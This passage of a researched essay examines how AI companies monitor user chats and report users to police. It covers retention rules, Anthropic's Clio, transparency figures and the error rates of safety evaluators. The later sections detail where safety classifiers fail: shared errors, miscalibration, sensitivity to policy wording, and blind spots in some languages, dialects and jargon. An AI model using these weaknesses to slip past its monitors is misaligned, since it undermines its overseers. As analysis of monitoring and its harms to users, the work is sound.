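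Hussain and Vincent also collect reports of older state systems. Russia's Oculus project uses automated text detection to suppress online material and monitor people who share it. Iranian agencies have used language software to estimate public attitudes. These systems are closer to surveillance, but they may not use large language models, and they too examine what people publish.

So it is still a forecast that classifying public posts will lead to searching private chats for political opinions. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) likewise reports no evidence that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT engage in "proactive surveillance". This is somewhat reassuring, though outsiders would find little evidence of a secret search.

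### Does being watched change what people do?

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Most of the public learned only then that the agency had been collecting data from large internet companies. Researchers could therefore compare people's behavior before and after the news to look for a "chilling effect", in which people avoid lawful activities because somebody may be watching.

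Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose them with a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. To separate a sudden fall from a gradual trend, he fitted the equation

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*A*ₜ + β₃*P*ₜ + error.

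Here *Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*, β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the monthly growth before the revelations. *A*ₜ changes from 0 to 1 in June 2013, so β₂ measures the sudden change in views that month. *P*ₜ counts the months since then, so β₃ measures how much the monthly growth changed.

Views fell immediately by about 995,000, more than 30% of the figure for May. Excluding the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers during two periods of fighting in Gaza, the fall was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

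Some of this fall had nothing to do with terrorism, since views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month. That leaves about 10 percentage points that the revelations could explain. Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles about security agencies, which should have worried readers less. In one analysis, views of the sensitive articles fell by 26% and views of the agency articles by 19%. In another, which accounted for each month's figure tending to resemble the last, the falls were 25% and 7%. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the statistical model. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the revelations, which would exaggerate the fall.

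It is unclear how long the effect lasted. The downward trend appears only if the Hamas article is left out. Penney himself cites Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and privacy tool use, which found that people's new habits "faded quickly".

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tested the same idea on Google searches. They asked raters which of 282 search terms might get a person into trouble with the government or with a friend. They compared search volumes before and after June 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Tucker gave the results in a letter that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. US searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. In the other countries, people also searched less for personal subjects such as "eating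 disorder".

Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, had expected an effect and Tucker had expected none, so wishful thinking is a little less likely to explain the result. The main weakness is that Google Trends measures a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches, so a term can seem to decline because people are searching more for other things. The data also can't show whether users stopped looking or moved to another search engine.

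Surveys suggest that a minority of people change their behaviour in response to surveillance. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". It also found that 11% had avoided certain search terms. These figures are self-reported, and people may exaggerate or forget what they did.

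Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, ran an experiment instead, described in Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. She showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. She reminded some of them of government surveillance and measured how willing they were to give their opinion. Most participants supported or tolerated surveillance, and these participants were more willing to speak up when they thought the majority agreed with them and less willing when they thought it did not. An experiment can isolate the effect of a reminder better than a comparison of months can, but this one measured what people said they would do about an invented post. The effect also varied with participants' attitudes, and dividing the sample by attitude left fairly small groups.

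The effect in these studies did not depend on anyone being punished. Penney notes that there is no evidence that anyone has been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, and suggests that readers feared something vaguer, such as being labelled a deviant or having their interests exposed. The evidence supports a modest effect on a minority of people, at least for a while after they learn that someone is watching.

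People seem to tell chatbots more than they tell anyone else. Many respondents to a survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about privacy. The women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* often thought chatbots riskier than search engines or period-tracking apps, and some feared surveillance and prosecution over reproductive health. Yet they disclosed more when chatbots asked friendly follow-up questions, and they tended to dismiss dangers that seemed abstract. Cotton points to earlier research in which people revealed more about drugs, crime and suicidal thoughts to computers than to other people.

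This counts against a strong chilling effect among chatbot users today. It also means that a search of their conversations would reveal more than a search of their web history. Users may be candid only because they don't think about the checking. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, describes one user who noticed it. The AI replied "Please don't say that" to an intimate message, the conversation broke off, and she felt "humiliated". This is one person's account, but the harm did not depend on her changing her behaviour or on a human reading the message.

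All these studies concern surveillance that people know about. A secret search has no chilling effect, but it gives whoever runs it the same power over the people it identifies. Chilling effects are therefore a poor measure of total harm, and a company could reduce them by disclosing less about its monitoring.

### Objections

One objection is that the rules on storage and access matter much more than the cost of checking, because the AI companies already have the conversations. Nobody can search text that a company has deleted. If the company keeps the text, police who already have a name can demand that person's chats and read them without an evaluator.

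Authorities can demand a known suspect's stored chats without using an evaluator, but they can't demand the chats of "everyone who dislikes the minister" until something has identified those people. Deleting the text of chats gives limited protection, because an evaluator can read each message as it arrives and store only a label, such as "opposition supporter", against the account. Limits on storage therefore have to cover labels and scores as well as text.

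Another objection is that a machine scan is not much of an intrusion. When an evaluator clears a harmless message, no person learns anything, whereas a human reviewer may recognise a neighbour, gossip or remember what they read. The main model already had to process the message on the company's servers to write an answer, so running one more program on it hardly seems to make a difference.

The main model processes a message to answer the user, but the evaluator processes it to give someone else information about the user. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* adds that when algorithms do the monitoring, everything gets some scrutiny, and anything flagged as suspicious gets more. Searches and page views after June 2013 suggest that people respond to mass digital surveillance. Marthews and Tucker describe the sceptics' opposing view that a police car by the road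 affects drivers because it signals interest in them personally, while mass digital surveillance singles out nobody.

How much privacy a user loses depends on what the evaluator records. If it approves a message and keeps no record, the user loses little privacy, and much less than if a person had read the message. If it attaches a lasting label to the user's account, the lack of a human reader does little to protect the user's privacy, because a person can look up the label at any time.

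Better evaluators could protect privacy by reducing the number of conversations that people read. Suppose a million conversations include 100 real violations. An evaluator that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations sends about 10,000 of them to human reviewers, while one that wrongly flags 0.1% sends about 1,000. The benefit lasts only while the company looks for the same content. If it uses the better evaluator to look for ten kinds of content instead of one, and each search wrongly flags a different 0.1%, reviewers again receive about 10,000 harmless conversations.

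The strongest objection is that monitoring prevents serious harm, including harm to privacy. Hussain and Vincent cite a report that attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people. An AI company that never looked for such attacks would put the attackers' privacy above that of their victims. OpenAI likewise could hardly have discovered the protest-monitoring tool without examining how people were using ChatGPT.

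This justifies having evaluators, but not every use of them. The harm prevented can justify a search for weapons or hacking, which affects relatively few people, but a search for party supporters affects a great many and prevents no comparable harm. A good reason to block a message also doesn't automatically justify keeping a record of it.

Bankston and Soltani draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that when technology removes a practical limit on watching people, the law can replace it with a new one. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a cap on the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. To apply such a cap to evaluators, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a search. If every scan counted, checking a billion conversations a day would exceed any plausible cap. But software could label everyone's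 politics without using up the cap if only conversations opened by a person counted. A cap on the labels stored against people's accounts would address that danger more directly.

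## What do AI companies monitor now, and who else sees the results?

Any limit on the labels companies store against people's accounts would have to start from what they already store. OpenAI and Anthropic search their users' chats for dangerous content. Their staff read some of the chats they find, and the companies report a small number of users to the police. Stored chats can also end up in court, with journalists or with a new owner.

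### What the companies look for

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a safety system for ChatGPT that combines classifiers and reasoning models with blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The system examines users' behaviour as well as their words. OpenAI also goes beyond moderation and monitors users, looking for warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or several separate ones.

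Anthropic also runs specialised classifiers in real time and adds human review, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Google has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into the public versions of Gemini.

OpenAI has widened what it monitors for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that the company's investigators used to look for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and the sexual exploitation of children, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Monitoring can expand for good reasons, as it did here after ChatGPT had drawn some users into delusions and had offered to help plan a suicide.

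OpenAI also writes "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about possible dangers in sensitive conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI found that the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes.

AI companies also review conversations to improve their models, not only to detect misuse. OpenAI uses AI judges to search millions of conversations for faults in its models. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, to rate and criticise the answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, so a person may read a chat even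 if no evaluator flagged it.

### When staff step in

When OpenAI's system flags a chat or an account, trained reviewers look at the flagged text, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date.

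OpenAI treats self-harm differently. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, it directs people to crisis lines and, to respect their privacy, does not automatically refer them to the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress but doesn't give the parent access to the chats.

OpenAI has said that "a small team" reviews users' plans to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. A small team limits how many private chats people read, but a real warning may wait in a queue as a result.

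Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, it allows Anthropic to share personal data with the police if the company believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Anthropic's policy on government requests has a narrower exception, for emergencies that involve imminent physical harm or death. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse might justify disclosure under the privacy policy but not under that exception.

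### How long the records last

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gave these periods for consumer accounts in July 2026:

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days |
| Chats used for training, with the user's permission | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed |
| Feedback, with the data attached to it | 5 years |
| A chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
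| Safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic keeps chats longer when an automated system flags them, and it lists no shorter period for chats whose flags a reviewer later rejects. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. A mistaken flag can therefore reduce a user's privacy even if Anthropic takes no action against the account.

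OpenAI's April statement describes how its reviewers work but gives no retention periods. Business customers can negotiate different terms with either company, including zero data retention.

### Clio's two sets of rules

Anthropic built Clio to discover what people use Claude for without choosing the categories in advance, unlike evaluators, which search for things that somebody has already prohibited. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what task the user wanted done. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar. A model then looks at samples from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and description for it. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "Writing assistance" down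 to help with writing a dark comedy.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a billion conversations would cost about $490,000, roughly half as much as checking them with GPT-4o at 2025 prices.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it sets a minimum size for each cluster and tells the model to leave out private details. A model then audits the cluster descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. This includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no cluster with private information remained after the audit. This is good evidence that the safeguards work, but it does not guarantee privacy.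 Because Clio produces free text, the team could not easily apply formal methods such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the result.

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and for this purpose it drops some of the protections.

| | Research | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Audit for private details | Yes | No |
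| Link from results to accounts | No | Possible |
| Access | Analysts | A small number of authorised staff |

The protections would hinder enforcement, since staff can't ban an account they can't identify. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, so an evaluator that judged each chat separately would have missed the pattern. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

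Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out private conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, then used Clio to group them into clusters. Staff reviewed the clusters, read a limited number of conversations and removed some accounts, mostly for prohibited campaigning tasks such as producing campaign material. Anthropic was looking for political topics and prohibited uses, and Tamkin and colleagues describe no action against anyone for their opinions. With a different prompt, however, much the same process could sort users by party.

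Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse Clio in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties. Anthropic restricts access, limits how much data Clio collects and how long it keeps the data, and does not automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone. Clio does not support analysis by location. Apart from the location limit, the protections are largely rules that Anthropic sets and enforces itself.

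Clio can't find a lone gunman, because it detects only patterns that recur across many conversations. To find one, a company has to check each chat.

### From a chat to an arrest

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as Constantin relates it, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. Because the statements were so severe, they went to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism.

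Investigators described this sequence of events, and Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by 5 October. Tech Times UK points out that Anthropic's published procedures broadly match the arrest report but don't establish how the company handled this chat. The investigators' term "key phrases" may also be a simplification, since Anthropic's documentation describes classifiers.

The charge does not prove that the woman intended to shoot anyone. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". People write in diaries about things they would never do, but a reviewer who reads about a planned shooting and then about a new gun can hardly assume the writer is harmless. A court may have to consider whether words typed to a chatbot count as a threat if the writer thought nobody would read them.

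According to a Tom's Hardware story linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), the woman's conversation with Claude was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

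O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort. A more accurate evaluator would not have changed the outcome, because the system had already detected the account and the referral depended on the threshold that the reviewers applied.

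The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and shared it with the police.

OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, citing CBS News, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account. OraCore argues that OpenAI should alert the police sooner, because its signal was already strong enough to trigger both the automated system and human review.

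This argument relies on hindsight. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many other people wrote similar things to ChatGPT in 2025 and harmed nobody. The case for reporting would be very strong if there were five such people, but with a thousand, a rule that flagged this shooter would also have sent the police to a thousand other homes.

OpenAI has since moved towards reporting more. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under its current rules, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria before the meeting with Canadian ministers that prompted the letter, so public anger doesn't fully explain the change. It also promised to periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence.

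Companies have a clear incentive to lower their thresholds for reporting users. If they fail to report a killer, the public is likely to hear about it, while a mistaken report may be known only to the person reported and the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, compares Anthropic's report with the Tumbler Ridge case and suggests that the company is trying to avoid a similar incident.

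Warning signs can also change the service a user receives. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would apply stricter limits to information that people could misuse if a user's recent chats suggested possible violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI is also working to apply these limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. A novelist whose chats about a murder plot were treated as a warning sign might find ChatGPT less helpful the next day without knowing why.

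### How stored chats reach other people

An AI company that refers a user to the police has found the suspect itself, and it can make the referral before any judge has seen the evidence. In an ordinary investigation, the police start with a suspect and need a judge's approval to read the suspect's chats.

Under rules in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI gives US authorities the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. For other account data, a subpoena or court order is enough. OpenAI may waive these requirements if it believes it must disclose data to prevent death or serious physical injury. The police can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek legal approval, and then for another 90. OpenAI notifies the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could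 be dangerous.

OpenAI also requires each request to identify the accounts it covers. A demand for the chats of everyone who had criticised a minister would not meet this requirement. The rule helps protect against the kind of search that cheap evaluators make possible, but it is a company policy, and a government could pass a law that overrides it.

Private parties can also ask for data. OpenAI (2026) has a separate process for civil subpoenas, which people use to obtain evidence for lawsuits. The company releases information only as the law permits, and notifies users first where possible and appropriate. A user's opponent in a dispute over money or child custody could therefore seek records that a company keeps to catch criminals.

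Leaks can also expose chats to outsiders without a warrant or subpoena. Cox based his report on leaked internal documents and real prompts, so a newsroom saw what some ChatGPT users had written. Removing usernames gives limited protection if the prompts contain intimate details. A break-in could do more damage if the intruders reached systems that link chats to accounts.

If a company fails, its creditors may also want to sell its records. Character.AI, an AI companion service that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

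In early December, a buyer won the auction for the Character.AI platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. If a court approves the sale, the buyer will hold what adult users confided in Character.AI.

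### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often governments ask them for user data. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its *Trust & transparency* for 2026, and Anthropic's reports for each half of 2025.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for other account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
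| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026. Growth in the number of users may explain some of the increase. The totals are still tiny for a service with more than 900 million users.

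The companies do not hand over data every time. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of the requests for content it received and for seven of the 20 requests for other data. A low share may mean that a company refused requests, or only that it had no matching records.

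These tables of government requests leave out reports that companies make on their own initiative. If Anthropic reported the woman in Florida, as the arrest report states, she would not be counted in them unless the police also asked for her data. Anthropic publishes the number of US national security demands separately, after a year's delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

The one figure OpenAI has published for its own referrals to law enforcement is more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. In the first half of the year, governments asked OpenAI for the content of chats less than once a day. If these rates are typical, the police now learn of more ChatGPT users from OpenAI's referrals than from their own requests for chats.

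AI companies report child sexual abuse far more often than anything else. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. OpenAI says a report may include information about the user as well as the illegal content. It also says it may submit several reports about one person, so the number of users involved is smaller than the number of reports, possibly much smaller.

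The figure of 200 is hard to interpret. OpenAI gave no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny notes, and no earlier figure for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. They also can't tell from the figure how many chats staff read to find these cases, or how many of the people they reported turned out to be harmless. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. If the report includes the outcomes of referrals, outsiders could start to judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

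## How often do evaluators flag or block harmless users?

When an evaluator looks for something very rare, such as a user planning an attack, almost everyone it flags can be harmless, even if it judges almost every harmless conversation correctly.

### Why most flags for a rare threat are false

Suppose an AI company handles a billion conversations, 1,000 of which contain a real threat. Suppose also that its evaluator catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless conversations. (These numbers are invented.) The evaluator would flag 950 real threats and about a million harmless conversations, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, would be about 0.1%.

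The general formula is

precision = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*a*).

Here π is the share of conversations that contain a threat, *c* is the share of threats the evaluator catches, and *a* is its false positive rate. With π at one in a million, cutting *a* to a tenth of its value would raise the precision almost tenfold, while catching every threat instead of 95% would hardly change it.

A company can also check the flagged conversations again, with a larger model or with people. Suppose this second check keeps 95% of the real threats and 1% of the false flags.

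| Stage | Real threats | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the evaluator | 950 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| After the second check | About 900 | About 10,000 | About 8% |

That is a great improvement, but 11 in 12 of the remaining conversations are still harmless.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that a harmless conversation the evaluator wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second check. This is optimistic, because the million false flags are conversations such as crime novels, chemistry lessons and jokes about murdering the boss, and a second model trained on similar examples may wrongly flag them for the same reasons. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, precision would fall from 8% to about 0.9%.

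In work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that evaluators share errors. Two separate evaluators' scores were more alike than a probe's and an evaluator's, so a probe and an evaluator make a better pair than two evaluators. The test used jailbreak attempts, and the pattern might differ for harmless conversations. Human reviewers know things that models don't, but they read the same text, which may not reveal whether someone is planning a shooting or writing in a "diary".

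### Real traffic and hard tests

The invented rate of 0.1% is not far from what Anthropic has measured. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its probe-based cascade on the real traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", in which the evaluators score messages without affecting users. The cascade flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Anthropic's original evaluators did worse in an earlier test. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations. This is a rough estimate because the increase amounts to only about 19 conversations.

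An average error rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users the errors affect. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens, but a biology student may ask every day. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate evaluator did.

The rate was much higher for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in 2026 with stricter safeguards. These safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US calls this a false positive rate of roughly 5% and says legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in his company's tests. Both figures can be right, because the 5% is a share of all sessions, including those of people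 who never mention security. It also counts requests that Anthropic meant to block, not only mistakes.

Published tests of evaluators usually give far higher error rates. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public test sets into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models on them. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. All four guard models flagged a smaller share of the harmless items than the general-purpose models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 35% and 50% of the harmful ones.

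These rates can't be used to estimate how many real conversations would be wrongly flagged. Test makers choose many of the harmless items because they look harmful, whereas most real messages are ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a line of code. The hard tests better show how an evaluator performs on messages from people whose work or life resembles what it is meant to detect, such as a novelist who writes about poisoners.

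The labels in these tests can be wrong too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an English benchmark that labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, so an evaluator that allows the request is counted as missing a harmful one.

Misses are harder to count in real traffic than flags, because someone has to search the unflagged conversations for them. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations from a mental health AI. If a sample of that size contains no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%. That limit is useful for a fairly common problem such as suicidal thoughts, but not for a threat that occurs once in a million conversations.

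### Can a company trust the score?

A company that sends only high-scoring conversations to reviewers needs the scores to be reliable. An evaluator is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To measure calibration error, Hu sorted each model's verdicts into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The average gap ranged from 13 percentage points for OLMo 2 to 37 for Llama 3.1. All six general-purpose models were overconfident.

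There is an easy partial remedy, called temperature scaling. If *z* is the logarithm of the odds that an item is harmful, according to the model, the corrected probability is

*p* = σ(*z*/*T*),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability, as in a probe, and *T* is a number chosen to fit a labelled sample. Hu's models needed a *T* between 2.7 and 9. A confidence of 99% then shrinks to 85% at the lower end and to 62% at the upper. This correction cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its former size.

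The correction changed no verdicts, however, so a model that had wrongly flagged the chemistry teacher would still flag her, but with less confidence. Because half the test items are harmful, even the corrected scores would be much too high for ordinary traffic.

Scores can still help a company decide which items people should review. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma 2 9B. For OLMo 2 it was still 25%, because that model made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

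### Does the evaluator follow the policy?

An evaluator that takes its policy as text should change its verdicts when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only the wording changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on records of AI agents' actions. They reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. They also compared a strict version of the policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Because models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, they ran each original prompt three times and subtracted this background variation from the effect of the rewrites.

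| Evaluator | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | None | 59.0% |

The wording of the policy clearly affects the models' verdicts. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient version, 515 went from unsafe to safe. A company could therefore keep the same list of prohibited subjects and flag many more people by replacing "clear and significant violations" with "any violation". The effect on ordinary conversations would be smaller than the table implies, because half of the team's main sample was borderline cases.

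The models' verdicts also changed in response to edits that should not matter. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, beyond the background variation. Whether an exception for teachers protects a teacher may therefore depend partly on where it appears in the policy.

GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, did not have this problem. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases and equivalent policies. That seems harsh, because rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than repeating the same prompt did, so the changes look random. But randomness is hardly better for a user near the threshold, because the same message could pass one day and lead to a ban the next.

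### Languages, dialects and jargon

Errors also fall unevenly on people who write in different languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five systems on sentences in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful sentences were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The harmless ones shared words or phrases with hate speech, for instance because they quoted it in order to condemn it. These are the results for the two largest guard models in three of the languages:

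| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models barely distinguish hateful Hindi from harmless Hindi when it is written in Latin letters, as many people type it. Their false positive rate is lowest for Hindi because they flag less of everything in it, including the hate. A fair comparison between languages has to report missed hate as well as false positives.

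Larger models did not close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Between a small version of Qwen3Guard and the 8B version, this rate rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi. The average for the other nine languages rose from 65% to 81%.

Both guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so they might do better at their intended task. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that makes its own safety systems, but they used public test sets and open models, so others can check the results.

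Evaluators can also treat dialects of the same language differently. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Maarten Sap's team, in which classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if African Americans wrote them. People labelling tweets were less likely to call one offensive if they knew the writer's likely dialect, so some of the bias came from the training labels. Those classifiers are old, but *Not Safe for All* (2026) finds similar failures with dialects in the safety filters of image generators.

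Newer evaluators vary in how much a text's language or script affects their accuracy. The evaluator in HaloGuard 1.0 still flags some harmless text only because it is in a non-Latin script, even after training meant to prevent this. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), some evaluators for AI agents made slightly more errors in languages such as Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, while two recent models showed no change in any language.

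Professional language is another weak point. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 expert-labelled items in finance, medicine and law. One harmful request asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations, meaning reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. A general evaluator may misread the word in its everyday sense. Training on such terms helped the team's own evaluator beat WildGuard, a leading general one, by up to 8.9% on questions and 15.3% on answers. But experts' labels can be too strict. The team's examples of harmful requests include one about arbitrage betting, which the team notes isn't always illegal.

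### What a false flag costs the user

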